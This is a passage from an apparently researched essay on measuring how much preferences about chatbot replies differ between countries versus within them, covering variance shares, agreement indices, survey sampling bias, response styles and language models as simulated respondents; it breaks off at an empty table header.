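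Instead of repeating the whole study, researchers could show each person a few of the same replies some weeks later, when they are unlikely to remember their earlier scores. The delay avoids the problem with PRISM's side-by-side copies. However, researchers could mistake a change of mind for noise, and a rater who always picks the longest reply without reading it would appear perfectly consistent.

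The raw share describes how well country predicts someone's next rating, noise included. The corrected share is better for working out what people want. Even after the correction, 87.5% of the stable disagreement in this example is within countries.

### Which countries count, and how much

Suppose 80% of people say yes in country A, 50% in country B and 20% in country C. If the countries count equally, the between-country variance is 0.06 and the share is 24%. If country B has 80% of the total population and the others have 10% each, weighting by population gives a variance of 0.018 and a share of 7%.

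Weighting countries equally shows how much they differ from one another, while weighting them by population shows how much of the disagreement among all their people is between countries. A developer would want to weight countries by its number of users in each, which may give a different result. Pooling the data without choosing weights implicitly weights countries by sample size, so in PRISM the United States and the United Kingdom would count for more.

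As the earlier five-country calculation showed, a share estimated from only a few countries is also a rough estimate for countries in general. Jungherr and colleagues picked their nine countries deliberately. If they had drawn them at random, the 95% confidence interval for the between-country variance would run from just under half the estimate to almost four times it. The corresponding interval around their ICC of 4.8% would run from about 2% to 16%. With 30 countries, the interval for the variance would run from about 0.6 to 1.8 times the estimate.

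Interviewing more people in the same nine countries would hardly narrow this interval. But the uncertainty applies only to claims about countries that weren't in the study. Interviewing 1,000 people in each of the nine countries is enough to measure their averages precisely.

### Choices and rankings

Many preference datasets contain choices instead of scores. When people choose between responses a and b, the crossed model becomes a model of the log-odds that rater i picks a:

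log-odds = (δ_a − δ_b) + (θ_ca − θ_cb) + (s_ia − s_ib)

The terms for how generously each country and rater scores cancel out, because they add the same amount to both replies. Choices therefore avoid the problem of people using a rating scale differently. But the model is logistic, so any ICC calculated from it is on the latent scale.

The fixation index is an easier method that stays on the raw scale. For two replies, p_c is the proportion of people in country c who choose a over b. When people pick one reply out of several, researchers can add up the variances for all the options:

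F = (sum of the variances of each option's percentages) / (sum of p_k(1 − p_k))

where p_k is the average proportion choosing option k. Suppose that in country A the four replies get 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of choices, and in country B they get 20%, 30%, 20% and 30%. The top is 0.01 + 0 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02, the bottom is 0.21 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.74, and F is 2.7%.

A ranking of four replies contains six choices between pairs, but these are not independent, because someone who ranks a above b and b above c has also ranked a above c. Researchers can instead treat the ranks 1 to 4 as scores. Everyone's average score is then 2.5, so differences in how generously people rate have no effect here either. Using ranks as scores assumes that the distance between first and second place is the same as between third and fourth.

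Kirk and colleagues collected scores in PRISM partly because researchers can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. A useful check is to calculate the between-country share twice, once from the scores and once from rankings derived from them. If the two results differ greatly, the way people use the scale is probably affecting one of them.

### Agreement within and between groups

Instead of splitting variance, some researchers compare how much raters agree with people in their own group and with people outside it. The usual measures have the form

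agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is the average difference between two raters' judgments of the same item. The expected disagreement is what the average difference would be if their judgments were paired at random across items. The measure is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. For within-group agreement, both raters come from the same group. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) extended the measure to pairs with one rater from each of two groups.

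They applied it to judgments of facial expressions in videos, made by people in Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur and Budapest. For contentment, agreement was 0.45 within Mexico City and 0.64 within Kuala Lumpur, but about zero between the two. People in each city had a fairly consistent idea of what contentment looks like, but the two cities' ideas were unrelated. For awe, agreement between Mexico City and Budapest was also low, at 0.08. But agreement within each city was only 0.12, so the low figure is little evidence of a difference between them.

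To account for this, Wong and colleagues divide the agreement between two groups by the square root of the product of the agreement within each. The result is 0.69 for awe and stays near zero for contentment. The corrected number approximates the correlation between the two groups' average judgments of each item, so it treats all disagreement within a city as noise, even when people really see things differently. It can show whether two countries' averages are correlated, but not how much of people's disagreement is between countries.

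*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) uses a simpler ratio, the Group Association Index, which is the agreement among a group's members divided by their agreement with everyone else. A value of 1 means that members agree with each other as much as they agree with outsiders. In one of the paper's datasets, about 4,300 people from eight world regions judged whether social media posts were offensive. The index was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America, 1.22 for Western Europe and 1.00 for China and culturally related countries.

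The index of 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa is the ratio of agreement within the region (0.142) to agreement with everyone else (0.104). If groups have similar average scores and a similar spread, agreement between groups is the share of variance that comes from judgments everybody has in common. Agreement within a group is that share plus the part specific to the group. The difference, 0.142 − 0.104, therefore suggests that only about 4% of the variance is specific to the region, even though the index is 1.36. The same group-specific share gives a higher index when people have less in common overall. The index reached 2.2 for people over 50 in the Chinese region, where agreement was 0.137 within the group and 0.061 with everyone else.

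The index can also fall below 1. People aged 18 to 30 from the Indian region agreed with each other less (0.063) than with people from elsewhere (0.100). This can happen when a group contains subgroups with opposing views, and some of those subgroups agree more with outsiders than with each other.

If people in one country score every reply 10 points higher, the measured agreement between countries falls, even if everyone likes the same replies best. The crossed model avoids this problem. Agreement measures also avoid it if they use rankings or scores measured from each country's average.

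### Common errors

**Testing significance instead of size.** A publication that gives p-values or significance stars but no variances may be describing a tiny difference. With 5,000 people in each of two countries, even the 51% to 49% gap, which has a between-country share of 0.04%, is statistically significant. Homan and colleagues avoid this error by reporting separately how likely a difference is to exist and how likely it is to be large. They put the probability that men and women differ at 89%, and the probability that the difference is large at 38%. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) finds a Group Association Index of 1.12 for Black raters. This remains significant after correcting for the number of tests, though the underlying values are close, at 0.257 and 0.230.

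Charts that rank countries by their average answer can mislead if they don't show how much people within each country vary. Two countries with averages of 4.2 and 4.8 on a seven-point scale will look far apart on an axis that runs from 4 to 5, but if people vary as much as in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues, the between-country share of the variance is about 5%. When the answers are ratings of replies, a chart of averages doesn't show whether countries differ in what people prefer or in how generously they score.

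If an analysis uses the number of ratings as its sample size and its model has no term for the rater, it wrongly treats each rating as if it came from a different person. Suppose 100 people in a country each score 50 replies, and differences in how generously they score make up 30% of the variance. The 5,000 ratings then contain about as much information on the country's average as ratings from 320 different people. With only 10 raters per country, chance differences in generosity would add 3% of the total variance to the apparent difference between countries. Prabhakaran and colleagues handle this with a permutation test. They shuffle the demographic labels among raters many times, keeping each rater's judgments together, and check how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

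A latent-scale ICC isn't comparable with a raw one, but publications don't always state which they report. A mention of logistic regression, π²/3 or 3.29 usually indicates the latent scale. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns that some statistical software, including Stata, reports the latent version. For the same countries, where 10% and 2% say yes, one publication could give a latent ICC of 18% and another a raw ICC of 3%.

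Verbal labels can also be misleading. *A simulation study for evaluating the performance of clustering measures* labels any ICC below 0.50 as "low". By that standard, even two countries that split 80/20 and 20/80 on a question would have a low between-country share.

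## Why small shares on single questions can still add up to distinct countries

A between-country share of 4% describes one question at a time. Knowing someone's country tells you little about their answer to any one such question. But small differences add up over many questions, so you can often tell someone's country from their answers to a long questionnaire. Researchers who study human values have long argued about which of these two facts matters more.

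### The dispute over national values

In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) asked how much values differ between countries and how far people in the same country share them. They used three surveys that measure values in different ways.

| Survey | Who answered | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | Students and teachers | 67 | 41,968 |
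| Portrait Values Questionnaire | Representative samples | 19, all in Europe | 42,359 |
| World Values Survey | Representative samples | 62 | 84,887 |

They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims about culture determining values are wrong. People nearly everywhere rated values associated with autonomy, competence and relationships as very important. If a national culture is a set of meanings that its members share, people in one country should answer similarly to each other and differently from people elsewhere. Only values about conformity seemed suitable for measuring culture in this sense.

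Fischer and Schwartz tested and ruled out two ways that surveys might understate differences between countries. First, people might judge themselves against their neighbors, so a person who is devout by world standards might call themselves average in a devout country. Second, people in different countries might use rating scales differently.

Other researchers have also found small shares. Geert Hofstede, whose dimensions are widely used to compare national cultures, calculated that nationality accounts for only 4.2% of the total variance in his data, as *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) notes. The same article cites a review of research on individualism in which country explained 1.2% of the variance in individuals' scores.

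Welzel (2021), in *Nationology*, takes the other side, summarizing a paper he wrote with Plamen Akaliyski, Michael Harris Bond and Michael Minkov. They argue that culture is collective by definition, so differences between individuals are the wrong thing to measure. Averaging many people's answers removes random noise and personal quirks and leaves the nation's central tendency, an effect they call the "miracle of aggregation". They compare a nation to a gravitational field that keeps subcultures in orbit around the national center, even though religion, language and region also pull on people.

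The evidence comes from the World Values Survey. Individuals' values clustered around their nation's average, and when people's answers were averaged by town or region, nations accounted for most of the remaining variation. Grouping people by ethnicity, language, religion or demographics explained almost nothing more.

Averaging people's answers by region can make countries account for a much larger share of the variance. Suppose that 4% of the variance is between countries, 1% is between regions of the same country, and 95% is between people in the same region. If a researcher averages the answers of 100 people in each region, the variance from personal differences falls from 0.95 to 0.0095, while the other two parts stay the same. Countries then account for 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0095), or 67%, of the variance between regional averages, even though people in the same region disagree as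 much as before.

Van Pinxteren describes a study in which Minkov and Hofstede tested whether regions resemble the rest of their own country. They used cluster analysis to group 299 regions in 28 countries by how similar their World Values Survey answers were. If national culture were unimportant, the groups would mix regions from different countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, 58 of 64 regions were grouped with the other regions of their own country.

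These results are good evidence that countries' averages differ by more than chance. But averaging removes people's lasting tastes along with the noise. That makes sense for mapping the world's cultures. A researcher studying which chatbot replies people want needs to measure those tastes too, so the relevant share is the one among individuals.

### How weak differences add up

Averaging over questions has a similar effect to averaging over people. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to come from country A or country B, and you have to guess which from their answers. The answers are on a scale and follow a bell curve with the same spread in each country. The between-country share on each question is F.

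Measure the answers in units of the within-country standard deviation, which is the square root of the within-country variance. If the two countries' averages are a distance d apart, each is d/2 from the middle. The between-country variance is then d²/4 and the within-country variance is 1, so

F = (d²/4) / (d²/4 + 1)

which rearranges to

d/2 = √(F / (1 − F))

For a share of 4%, d/2 is about 0.20. The best guess from one question is A if the answer is on A's side of the midpoint and B otherwise. This guess is right with probability Φ(0.20), or 58%, where Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve below the point x standard deviations above its average. That accuracy is close to the 60% in the earlier yes-or-no example with the same share.

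Now ask k questions, score each one so that a higher number is more typical of country A, and add up the scores. The gap between the two countries' average totals is k times as large as the gap on one question. If the answers are independent within each country, the spread of the totals is only √k times as large, because a person's unusual answers in one direction partly cancel their unusual answers in the other. The probability of guessing correctly is therefore

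Φ(√(kF / (1 − F)))

The table below applies this formula to questions that each have a share of 4%. The last column shows the between-country share of the total score, which is kF / (1 + (k − 1)F).

| Questions | Country guessed correctly | Between-country share of the total score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 4% |
| 10 | 74% | 29% |
| 25 | 85% | 51% |
| 100 | 98% | 81% |

Calculating the share for each of the 100 questions and then averaging gives 4%, while adding up each person's answers before calculating the share gives 81%. The 4% measures how much countries disagree on a typical question, and the 81% measures how well all the answers together separate them. So Fischer and Schwartz can be right that values vary mostly within countries, and Welzel and his co-authors can also be right that nations are culturally distinct.

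For the same reason, the share for a summary score isn't comparable with the share for a single question. For example, each alignment score in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* averages how close a person's answers are to a language model's across dozens of survey questions. Country could explain much more of the variation in these scores than in answers to a typical question.

Population geneticists have had a very similar argument. In 1972, Richard Lewontin analyzed 17 blood groups and enzymes and found that 85.4% of human genetic diversity was within populations and only 6.3% was between the seven groups he treated as races. He concluded that racial classification had "virtually no genetic or taxonomic significance". Anthony Edwards replied in 2003 that combining small differences in many genes can still reveal which population a person comes from. Shen and Feldman (2022) write in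 *Diversity and its causes* that later studies support both findings. One study of 642,690 genetic markers found 88.9% of the variance within populations, yet researchers can use large numbers of markers to group people by continental ancestry. Novembre (2022) argues in *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* that Edwards's reply doesn't refute Lewontin's main point, because Lewontin was asking how much races differ at a typical gene. Shen and Feldman add that being able to infer ancestry doesn't justify traditional racial categories, which assume that the large differences in traits such as skin color are typical of the whole genome.

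### What happens when answers are correlated

The table assumes that, within a country, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. Real answers are often related. Someone who wants a chatbot to mention faith when comforting a grieving person may also want it to mention faith when giving marriage advice, so the second answer adds less information than the first.

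Suppose every pair of questions has a correlation of r within each country, after scoring all of them so that higher numbers are more typical of country A. The probability of a correct guess becomes

Φ(√(kF / ((1 − F)(1 + (k − 1)r))))

If the correlation between answers is 0.1, the guess is right 71% of the time with 25 questions and 73% with 100. Adding more questions can never raise this above 74%, the accuracy that 10 independent questions would give. In general, for a correlation of r, the limit is the accuracy of 1/r independent questions. A hundred questions about religion may therefore identify a country less accurately than 20 questions about different subjects.

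Correlations between answers can also make countries easier to recognize. For example, people who like warm replies might also tend to like humorous ones in both countries, while people in country A want more warmth and less humor on average than people in country B. Someone who wants warmth without humor would then be unusual in either country, but much less so in A. If each question has a share of 4% and the correlation between warmth and humor is 0.5, the two answers together identify the country 66% of the time, compared with 61% if they were independent. If people in A wanted more of both, the figure would be 59%.

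### Recognizing a country from real answers

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, tested how well people's values identify their country. They used the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with a similar European survey and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. They kept the 41 of its 59 question groups that suggest how people think others should behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They left out questions about how the world is, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practices, such as how often someone attends religious services.

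For the test, Agarwal and colleagues took 100 people each from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and matched each group to its country's population on sex, age and education. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, on four fifths of the 500 people and used it to predict where the rest came from. They repeated this until they had a prediction for everyone. The classifier predicted the right country for 89.4% of people, compared with 20% by chance.

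An accuracy of 89.4% is compatible with small differences on each question. If the 111 features used to encode each person's answers were independent and equally informative, and the five countries were equally far apart, an average between-country share of 4% to 5% per feature would be enough to reach it. But real answers are correlated, and a few questions with very large differences could produce the same accuracy, so the accuracy alone doesn't show how large the shares were. The five countries are also spread over three continents, and Danes, Norwegians and Swedes would probably be harder to tell apart.

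Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the same national differences in synthetic preference data. They gave language models each person's survey answers and demographic profile, and had the models write questions the person might ask a chatbot. For each question, the models also wrote one reply that fit the person's answers and one that went against them. The full dataset contains about 500,000 sets of a question and two replies, for 2,000 people in 20 countries.

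To compare people, the researchers used another model to turn each reply into numbers that represent its meaning. They subtracted the numbers for the rejected reply from those for the preferred one and averaged the results for each person. A classifier using these averages predicted the right country for 78.0% of the same 500 people. The subtraction is meant to cancel clues unrelated to values, such as a local dish that appears in both replies, but a clue in only one reply could still reveal the country.

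The drop from 89.4% to 78.0% suggests that most of the information about countries is kept in the conversion. But the people surveyed never saw these replies. Language models predicted which ones they would prefer, so the 78.0% doesn't show that people's own choices between chatbot replies would identify their country as reliably.

A dataset like this could also make countries easy to recognize by turning everyone in them into a stereotype. To check for this, Agarwal and colleagues measured how far apart people from the same country were in the survey and in the synthetic data. They made the two comparable by dividing each distance by the average distance between any two people in the same dataset. The resulting distances typically differed by 0.051, or about 5% of the average distance. The synthetic Indians, for example, were about as varied as the real ones. This is good evidence against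 stereotyping, but it doesn't show that each synthetic person has the right views, because the spread would be the same if two people in a country swapped opinions.

Language models trained on the data kept much less of the difference between countries. Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate version of Meta's Llama for each of the five countries. Each version moved closer to its country's scores in GLOBE, a separate survey of middle managers' cultural values. The average error fell by between 16% for Japan and 28% for India. But the versions remained very similar to one another and preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' GLOBE profiles.

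### A recognizable country can still be divided

If country A split 60/40 on each of 100 independent yes-or-no questions and country B split 40/60, you could tell from someone's answers which country they come from with 98% accuracy. Yet two people from the same country would disagree almost as often as two people from different countries. Over a quarter of the time, a random foreigner would agree with you on more questions than a random compatriot would.

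Identifying a person's country from their answers is easier than finding someone who agrees with them, because it relies on both countries' averages, which are known from many people's answers. A single compatriot may be far from the average. Hardly anyone sides with their country's majority on every question. If the majority is 60% on each question, only 0.6% of people agree with it on all of the first 10.

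Differences smaller than 60/40 can also be enough to identify a person's country. If the countries split 51/49 and 49/51 on each question, you could do so with 98% accuracy from answers to about 10,000 independent questions. Conversely, if 95% of people in both countries give the same answer to every question, nearly everyone agrees, but you can't tell from their answers where they come from. High accuracy therefore isn't evidence that people in a country agree on any particular response, or that one default would suit most of them.

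The human evaluation by Agarwal and colleagues has a similar limit. They showed 104 people in India, Brazil and Japan pairs of replies, one from Llama and one from the version trained on their country's data, and asked which was more typical of values commonly held in their country. Participants picked the trained version's reply with a probability of 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result wasn't statistically significant. These figures would probably be lower for ordinary requests, because the researchers selected 36 prompts on which the two models' values differed most. They didn't ask which reply participants preferred, because the participants were mostly young and male and didn't represent their countries. But someone in Japan can recognize a reply as typically Japanese and still prefer the other one.

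## Correcting for who was sampled and how they answered

The calculations in the last two sections use each country's data without correction. But people who answer surveys often differ from the rest of their country, and people in different countries don't always use an answer scale in the same way. Either problem can make countries appear to differ when they don't, or hide a real difference.

### Who joins an online panel

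Many studies of chatbot preferences recruit from online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for money or points. According to *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a German-language survey of 1,201 people on Prolific, respondents from this source are likely to be young, left-leaning and highly educated. They may also be unusually practiced at taking surveys. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compares the respondents to a single survey with all active Prolific members in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. The two groups were similar on most traits, but in all three countries the survey had a smaller share of people with under 100 approved submissions than Prolific's active membership did.

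Education and internet use matter here because opinions about AI vary with both. In the 25 countries surveyed for *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), people with less education were generally more worried about AI, and people who are online almost constantly were more likely to be excited about it. In Poland, 68% of near-constant users had heard a lot about AI, compared with 26% of everyone else, so an online panel would probably make Poles look better informed about AI than they are.

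The bias is larger in some countries than in others. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), an eight-country survey about AI, notes that online panels broadly resemble the population where most people have access to technology, but lean towards city dwellers in developing countries. *Online Surveys in Latin America* finds large biases even in countries where internet access is widespread, partly because survey companies haven't invested in recruiting poorer people. Maslovskaya (2022), in *Representativeness in six waves of CROss National Online Survey CRONOS*, found that samples represented some countries better than others even in an online panel that recruited at random in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia.

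Some surveys recruit people differently in different countries. For a survey with Google, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries. In the United States it used KnowledgePanel, which recruits people by writing to randomly chosen addresses. In the other 20 countries it used ordinary online panels and "river sampling", which recruits people while they are visiting other websites. If Americans' answers differ from those in other countries, the reason could be their opinions or the way Ipsos recruited them.

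Even samples described as "representative" need checking. CIP described one round of its Global Dialogues, with 1,000 participants from around 70 countries, as a "stratified representative sample". Such a sample might match the world's mix of regions or ages, but an average of about 14 people per country is too few to represent each country.

### How a biased sample can hide or reverse a gap

Suppose that in each of two countries, A and B, 70% of graduates and 40% of other people want a chatbot to point out weaknesses in their arguments. Graduates make up 20% of the population in A and 50% in B. The true proportion who want the behavior is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 46% in A and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55% in B. The table compares these figures with the results from two online panels that contain too many graduates.

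| | Graduates in A and B | Yes in A | Yes in B | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 20% and 50% | 46% | 55% | 0.8% |
| Panel with equal bias | 70% and 70% | 61% | 61% | 0% |
| Panel with more bias in A | 80% and 50% | 64% | 55% | 0.8% |

When both samples are 70% graduates, the gap disappears. When the sample is 80% graduates in A and 50% in B, the gap is as large as the real one but reversed. This could easily happen if A is a poorer country where mostly educated people join panels. The second panel's between-country share is about right, but a developer who relied on that panel would think people in A want the behavior more than people in B do. Both panels also show a clear majority in A for the behavior, although most people there don't want it.

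### Quotas, weights and random samples

The simplest remedy is a quota, which fixes how many people of each kind to interview. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* describes quotas on age and gender in every country. These wouldn't help in the graduate example, because a sample can have the right mix of ages and genders and still be 80% graduates. A quota on education would solve the problem if the panel has enough non-graduates. In Latin America, survey companies often have too few panel members from poorer groups.

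Post-stratification corrects the mix after the interviews, by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. The estimate for a country is

estimate = Σ (population share of group g) × (average answer of group g in the sample)

In the panel that is 80% graduates in country A, each graduate would count as 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 of a person and each non-graduate as 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 people. The estimate for A would then be 46%, which is correct.

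This correction makes the survey less precise. If the panel has 1,000 people in country A, the result depends mostly on the 200 non-graduates. A common formula for measuring the loss divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 1,000² / 3,250, or about 308. The survey is therefore only as precise as an evenly weighted one with about 308 people.

A bigger problem is that post-stratification assumes non-graduates in the panel answer like non-graduates outside it. Suppose the non-graduates who join panels in country A are unusually keen on technology, and 55% of them want the behavior, compared with 40% of all non-graduates there. The weighted estimate for A is then 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 58%, which is still 12 points too high and above country B. This may be one reason post-stratification did little to improve the samples in *Online Surveys in Latin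 America*. Sample matching, which picks panel members who resemble a random selection of the population, worked better, but the gains were small.

Researchers may want to correct for several traits at once, but then the groups become tiny. Four age groups, two genders, three education levels and five regions make 120 combinations. A sample of 1,000 has about eight people in each on average and may have nobody in some of them. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) deals with this in two steps:

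1. A multilevel model predicts the average answer for each of the 120 combinations. Where a combination has few people in the sample, the model relies more on what it has learned from similar people.
2. The researcher weights the 120 predictions by how many people of each kind live in the country.

MRP can make good use of small samples, but a between-country share calculated from its adjusted country averages will be too low. When a country has few respondents, the model pulls that country's average towards the overall average. With 10 people per country and a true share of 4%, the variance of the adjusted averages would give a share of only about 1%. Researchers should instead use the model's own estimate of the country variance (σ²_u). MRP also shares the main weakness of post-stratification, which is that it can't show whether the non-graduates in the panel are typical of non-graduates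 in general.

The strongest remedy is a probability sample, in which nearly everyone has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center uses such samples in its cross-national studies, according to its *International Surveys* page, usually with at least 1,000 interviews per country, and weights them by traits such as gender, age and education. In the United States, Pew writes to random addresses from a postal list that covers 90% to 98% of the population. 11% respond to the recruitment survey, but some of them decline to join the panel and others drop out later. The cumulative response rate for the 2025 surveys that Poushter and colleagues used was 3%.

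The response rate in *Hybrid Panels* sounds better, since 21% of the people invited started the survey, but all of them had already volunteered to join Prolific, and people who hadn't joined could not be invited. Pew Research Center (2023) compared American samples with known facts about the population on 25 questions. The random samples were least accurate for groups such as young adults and people with no more than a high school education, with average errors of 3.6 to 3.8 percentage points. The opt-in samples had larger errors than the random samples in every group, especially for young adults and Hispanic adults.

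Even when samples are random, the way people are interviewed can differ between countries. Pew Research Center's *Survey Mode and Sample Design* explains that about two thirds of Pew's international polls have historically been face to face, because that is the most reliable method in many countries. In the surveys that Poushter and colleagues used, interviewers visited people in 10 countries and phoned them in 13, while most Americans answered online. People sometimes give an interviewer a more respectable answer than they would give online, so part of a gap between India and the United States could come from the method.

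### People no weight can bring back

PRISM and OpenAI's study required participants to read English. Weighting can't recover the views of people who don't, because it only makes some respondents count for more than others. The same is true of people who are offline when a survey is conducted online. Suppose 60% of a country is online and 60% of these people say yes. If everyone offline would say no, the national figure is 36%, and if everyone offline would say yes, it is 76%. Interviewing more people online wouldn't narrow this range. The extremes are unlikely, but finding the true figure would require interviewing people who are offline.

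Whether this matters depends on whose preferences a researcher wants to know. A developer choosing a default for current users can ignore people who have never used a chatbot. For this purpose, an online panel may be closer to the right population than a random sample of all adults, although panel members aren't typical users either. A government that wants a chatbot to reflect its nation's values needs to hear from everybody. Poushter and colleagues found that fewer than half of adults in India and Kenya had heard even a little about AI, so a government there would have to ask many people about something they don't know.

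### The same question can mean different things

Translation is the most obvious source of trouble. Researchers who collect ratings of chatbot replies have to translate the replies as well as the questions. If the Hindi version of a warm reply sounds stiff, Indian participants will score it lower, and the crossed model will count this in θ_ck, the term meant to capture different preferences. A French translator also has to choose between the formal and informal words for "you", which changes how friendly a reply seems. Researchers could check for this by getting two independent translations and giving each to half of the participants. If the two halves differ as much as two countries do, the apparent gap between countries may come from the wording.

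A literal translation doesn't always carry the same meaning. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe how Gallup interviewed 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom to prepare for a survey in more than 140 countries. Participants generally took "AI" to mean chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused people, so Gallup defined AI by what people use it for and named specific tools. It chose different examples for each country in the hope that people would understand the question the same way, but it still has to check whether they do.

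The interviews also showed that a forced choice can hide what people think. When Gallup asked whether AI made them more hopeful or more worried, an Indian participant said she was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling. Respondents can now report mixed feelings, but those who tend to say yes to everything can distort the results more.

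### Habits of answering

Some people tend to agree with any statement, some prefer the ends of a scale and others prefer the middle. Researchers call these habits response styles. They distort comparisons between countries when they are more common in one than in another.

Suppose that in both countries 75% of people like a reply and 25% dislike it, all equally strongly. On a seven-point scale, people in country A express this with 7 and 1, while people in country B use 5 and 3. The average is 5.5 in A and 4.5 in B. The between-country variance is 0.25 and the total variance is 4, so about 6% of the variance appears to be between countries, even though opinions in the two countries are identical. A researcher can check for this by counting only whether people answered above or below the middle of the scale. In both countries, 75% answered above it, but this count leaves out how strongly people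 feel.

Agreeing by habit is easier to cancel out. If half of the people in both countries want chatbots to mention faith, but 10% of people in A agree with any statement, then 55% of A and 50% of B will say chatbots should mention faith. If the survey also asks whether chatbots should leave faith out, 55% of A will agree with that too, and 45% will disagree. Averaging the 55% who agree with the first statement and the 45% who disagree with the second gives 50%, the same as in B. However, reversed questions cause their own errors, because some people don't notice the reversal.

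Asking people to choose between replies avoids most of these habits, but some people may always pick the first reply, so researchers should vary the order. People who prefer the middle of a scale may also favor a balanced reply, and the survey by Zhang and colleagues includes one in each set of four.

### Testing whether a scale works the same way everywhere

Researchers often combine several questions into one score, such as how much a person wants religion in chatbot replies. They can then test for measurement invariance, which means that the questions relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in every country. The usual model is

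y_ij = τ_jc + λ_jc η_i + e_ij

Here y_ij is person i's answer to question j, and η_i is that person's underlying attitude. The loading λ_jc measures how strongly answers to question j in country c reflect that attitude. The intercept τ_jc is the expected answer when η_i = 0.

Suppose one of four questions is whether a chatbot should suggest a prayer before an exam. In country A, even people who aren't religious visit a shrine before exams, so people there rate this question one point higher than people elsewhere with the same attitude. The question's intercept is therefore one point higher in A, which raises A's average across the four questions by a quarter of a point, even if people in both countries want equally religious replies.

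To test for such problems, researchers first let the loadings and intercepts differ between countries. They then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts too, checking at each step whether the model fits the data much worse. Equal loadings are enough to compare how the attitude relates to something else, such as age. Comparing country averages also requires equal intercepts. Intercepts often aren't equal across dozens of countries, so researchers may settle for most intercepts being equal, or nearly equal.

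The answers can still be useful when the test fails. In the example, it would be wrong to conclude that people in A want more religious replies in general. But they do want the chatbot to suggest a prayer before an exam, and a developer deciding how the chatbot should answer worried students can use that result. Measurement invariance matters much less for claims about which reply people prefer to one prompt than for claims about an attitude behind many answers.

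### Language models as stand-in respondents

Surveys in many countries are expensive, so some researchers have language models answer instead of people. They describe a person to the model, such as a married 52-year-old German woman with an average income, and ask how she would answer. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested this method against the European Social Survey, a probability survey of 30 countries. For 685 people per country, it compared each person's answers to 42 questions with a model's simulated answers.

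The models partly reproduced differences between countries but almost none of the differences between individuals within a country. When Alibaba's Qwen model received only a person's gender, age and birth year, the simulated country averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a typical correlation of -0.03. Adding the country's name raised this to 0.52. The name alone did just as well, while a full profile with 20 traits did slightly worse, at 0.44. Within countries, the typical correlation between a person's real and simulated answers was at most 0.028, compared with 0.21 for a simple statistical model with five traits, including age and education.

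Averaging the real results of neighboring countries ranked countries about as well as the simulations did and came much closer to their actual average levels. The model also ranked countries backwards on 11 questions. In 10 of these, a higher number meant less of what the question asked about, and the prompt gave only a range such as "1-5". In a follow-up experiment, describing both ends of the scale in words largely removed the problem. The same number had meant different things in the model's answers and in people's, as it might in answers from two countries.

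Simulated answers can seriously distort a variance split, and the error can go in either direction. In Wang's main test, the simulated country averages were only 0.28 times as spread out as the real ones. Answers within countries were about 0.59 times as spread out as real answers. Because variance squares these numbers, the simulations kept about 8% of the between-country variance and 35% of the within-country variance. If the true between-country share were 10%, the simulated data would show

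0.10 × 0.28² / (0.10 × 0.28² + 0.90 × 0.59²) ≈ 2%

However, 95% of the simulated variance within countries was random variation that changed when Wang ran the model again. If a researcher removed it as noise, the share would rise to about 33%. The same data could therefore make nationality look almost irrelevant or very important, when the true share is 10%. Lowering the model's temperature, which makes its answers less random, would probably move the share towards 33%.

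Wang tested two small models from 2024, with prompts in English and respondents from Europe and Israel. Today's much larger models may do better. Models also seem to do better with more information about each person. In a study Wang cites, models given people's interviews or earlier survey answers, instead of a short list of traits, reproduced their answers 82% to 86% as consistently as the people themselves did two weeks later. Agarwal and colleagues likewise gave their models each person's survey answers, so their synthetic data probably preserve more individual differences than Wang's simulations. A researcher who has only ages, jobs and nationalities can't use a model to find out how much people in one country disagree.

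## How the between-country share varies by topic

On most survey questions about AI, less than 10% of the variance in people's answers is between countries. Among the ten questions in the table below, this share ranges from 1.5% for feeling more excited than concerned about AI to 14.4% for trusting China to regulate AI. But these questions are about AI in general or about rules for its use, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how people want chatbots to respond.

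The shares for 25 countries are new calculations based on percentages that Poushter and colleagues published for Pew. For the other two questions, researchers calculated the share from individual answers. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed an older Pew survey from 20 countries and territories, and Jungherr and colleagues asked people in nine countries about military AI.

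| Topic | Answer | Countries | Lowest and highest country | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
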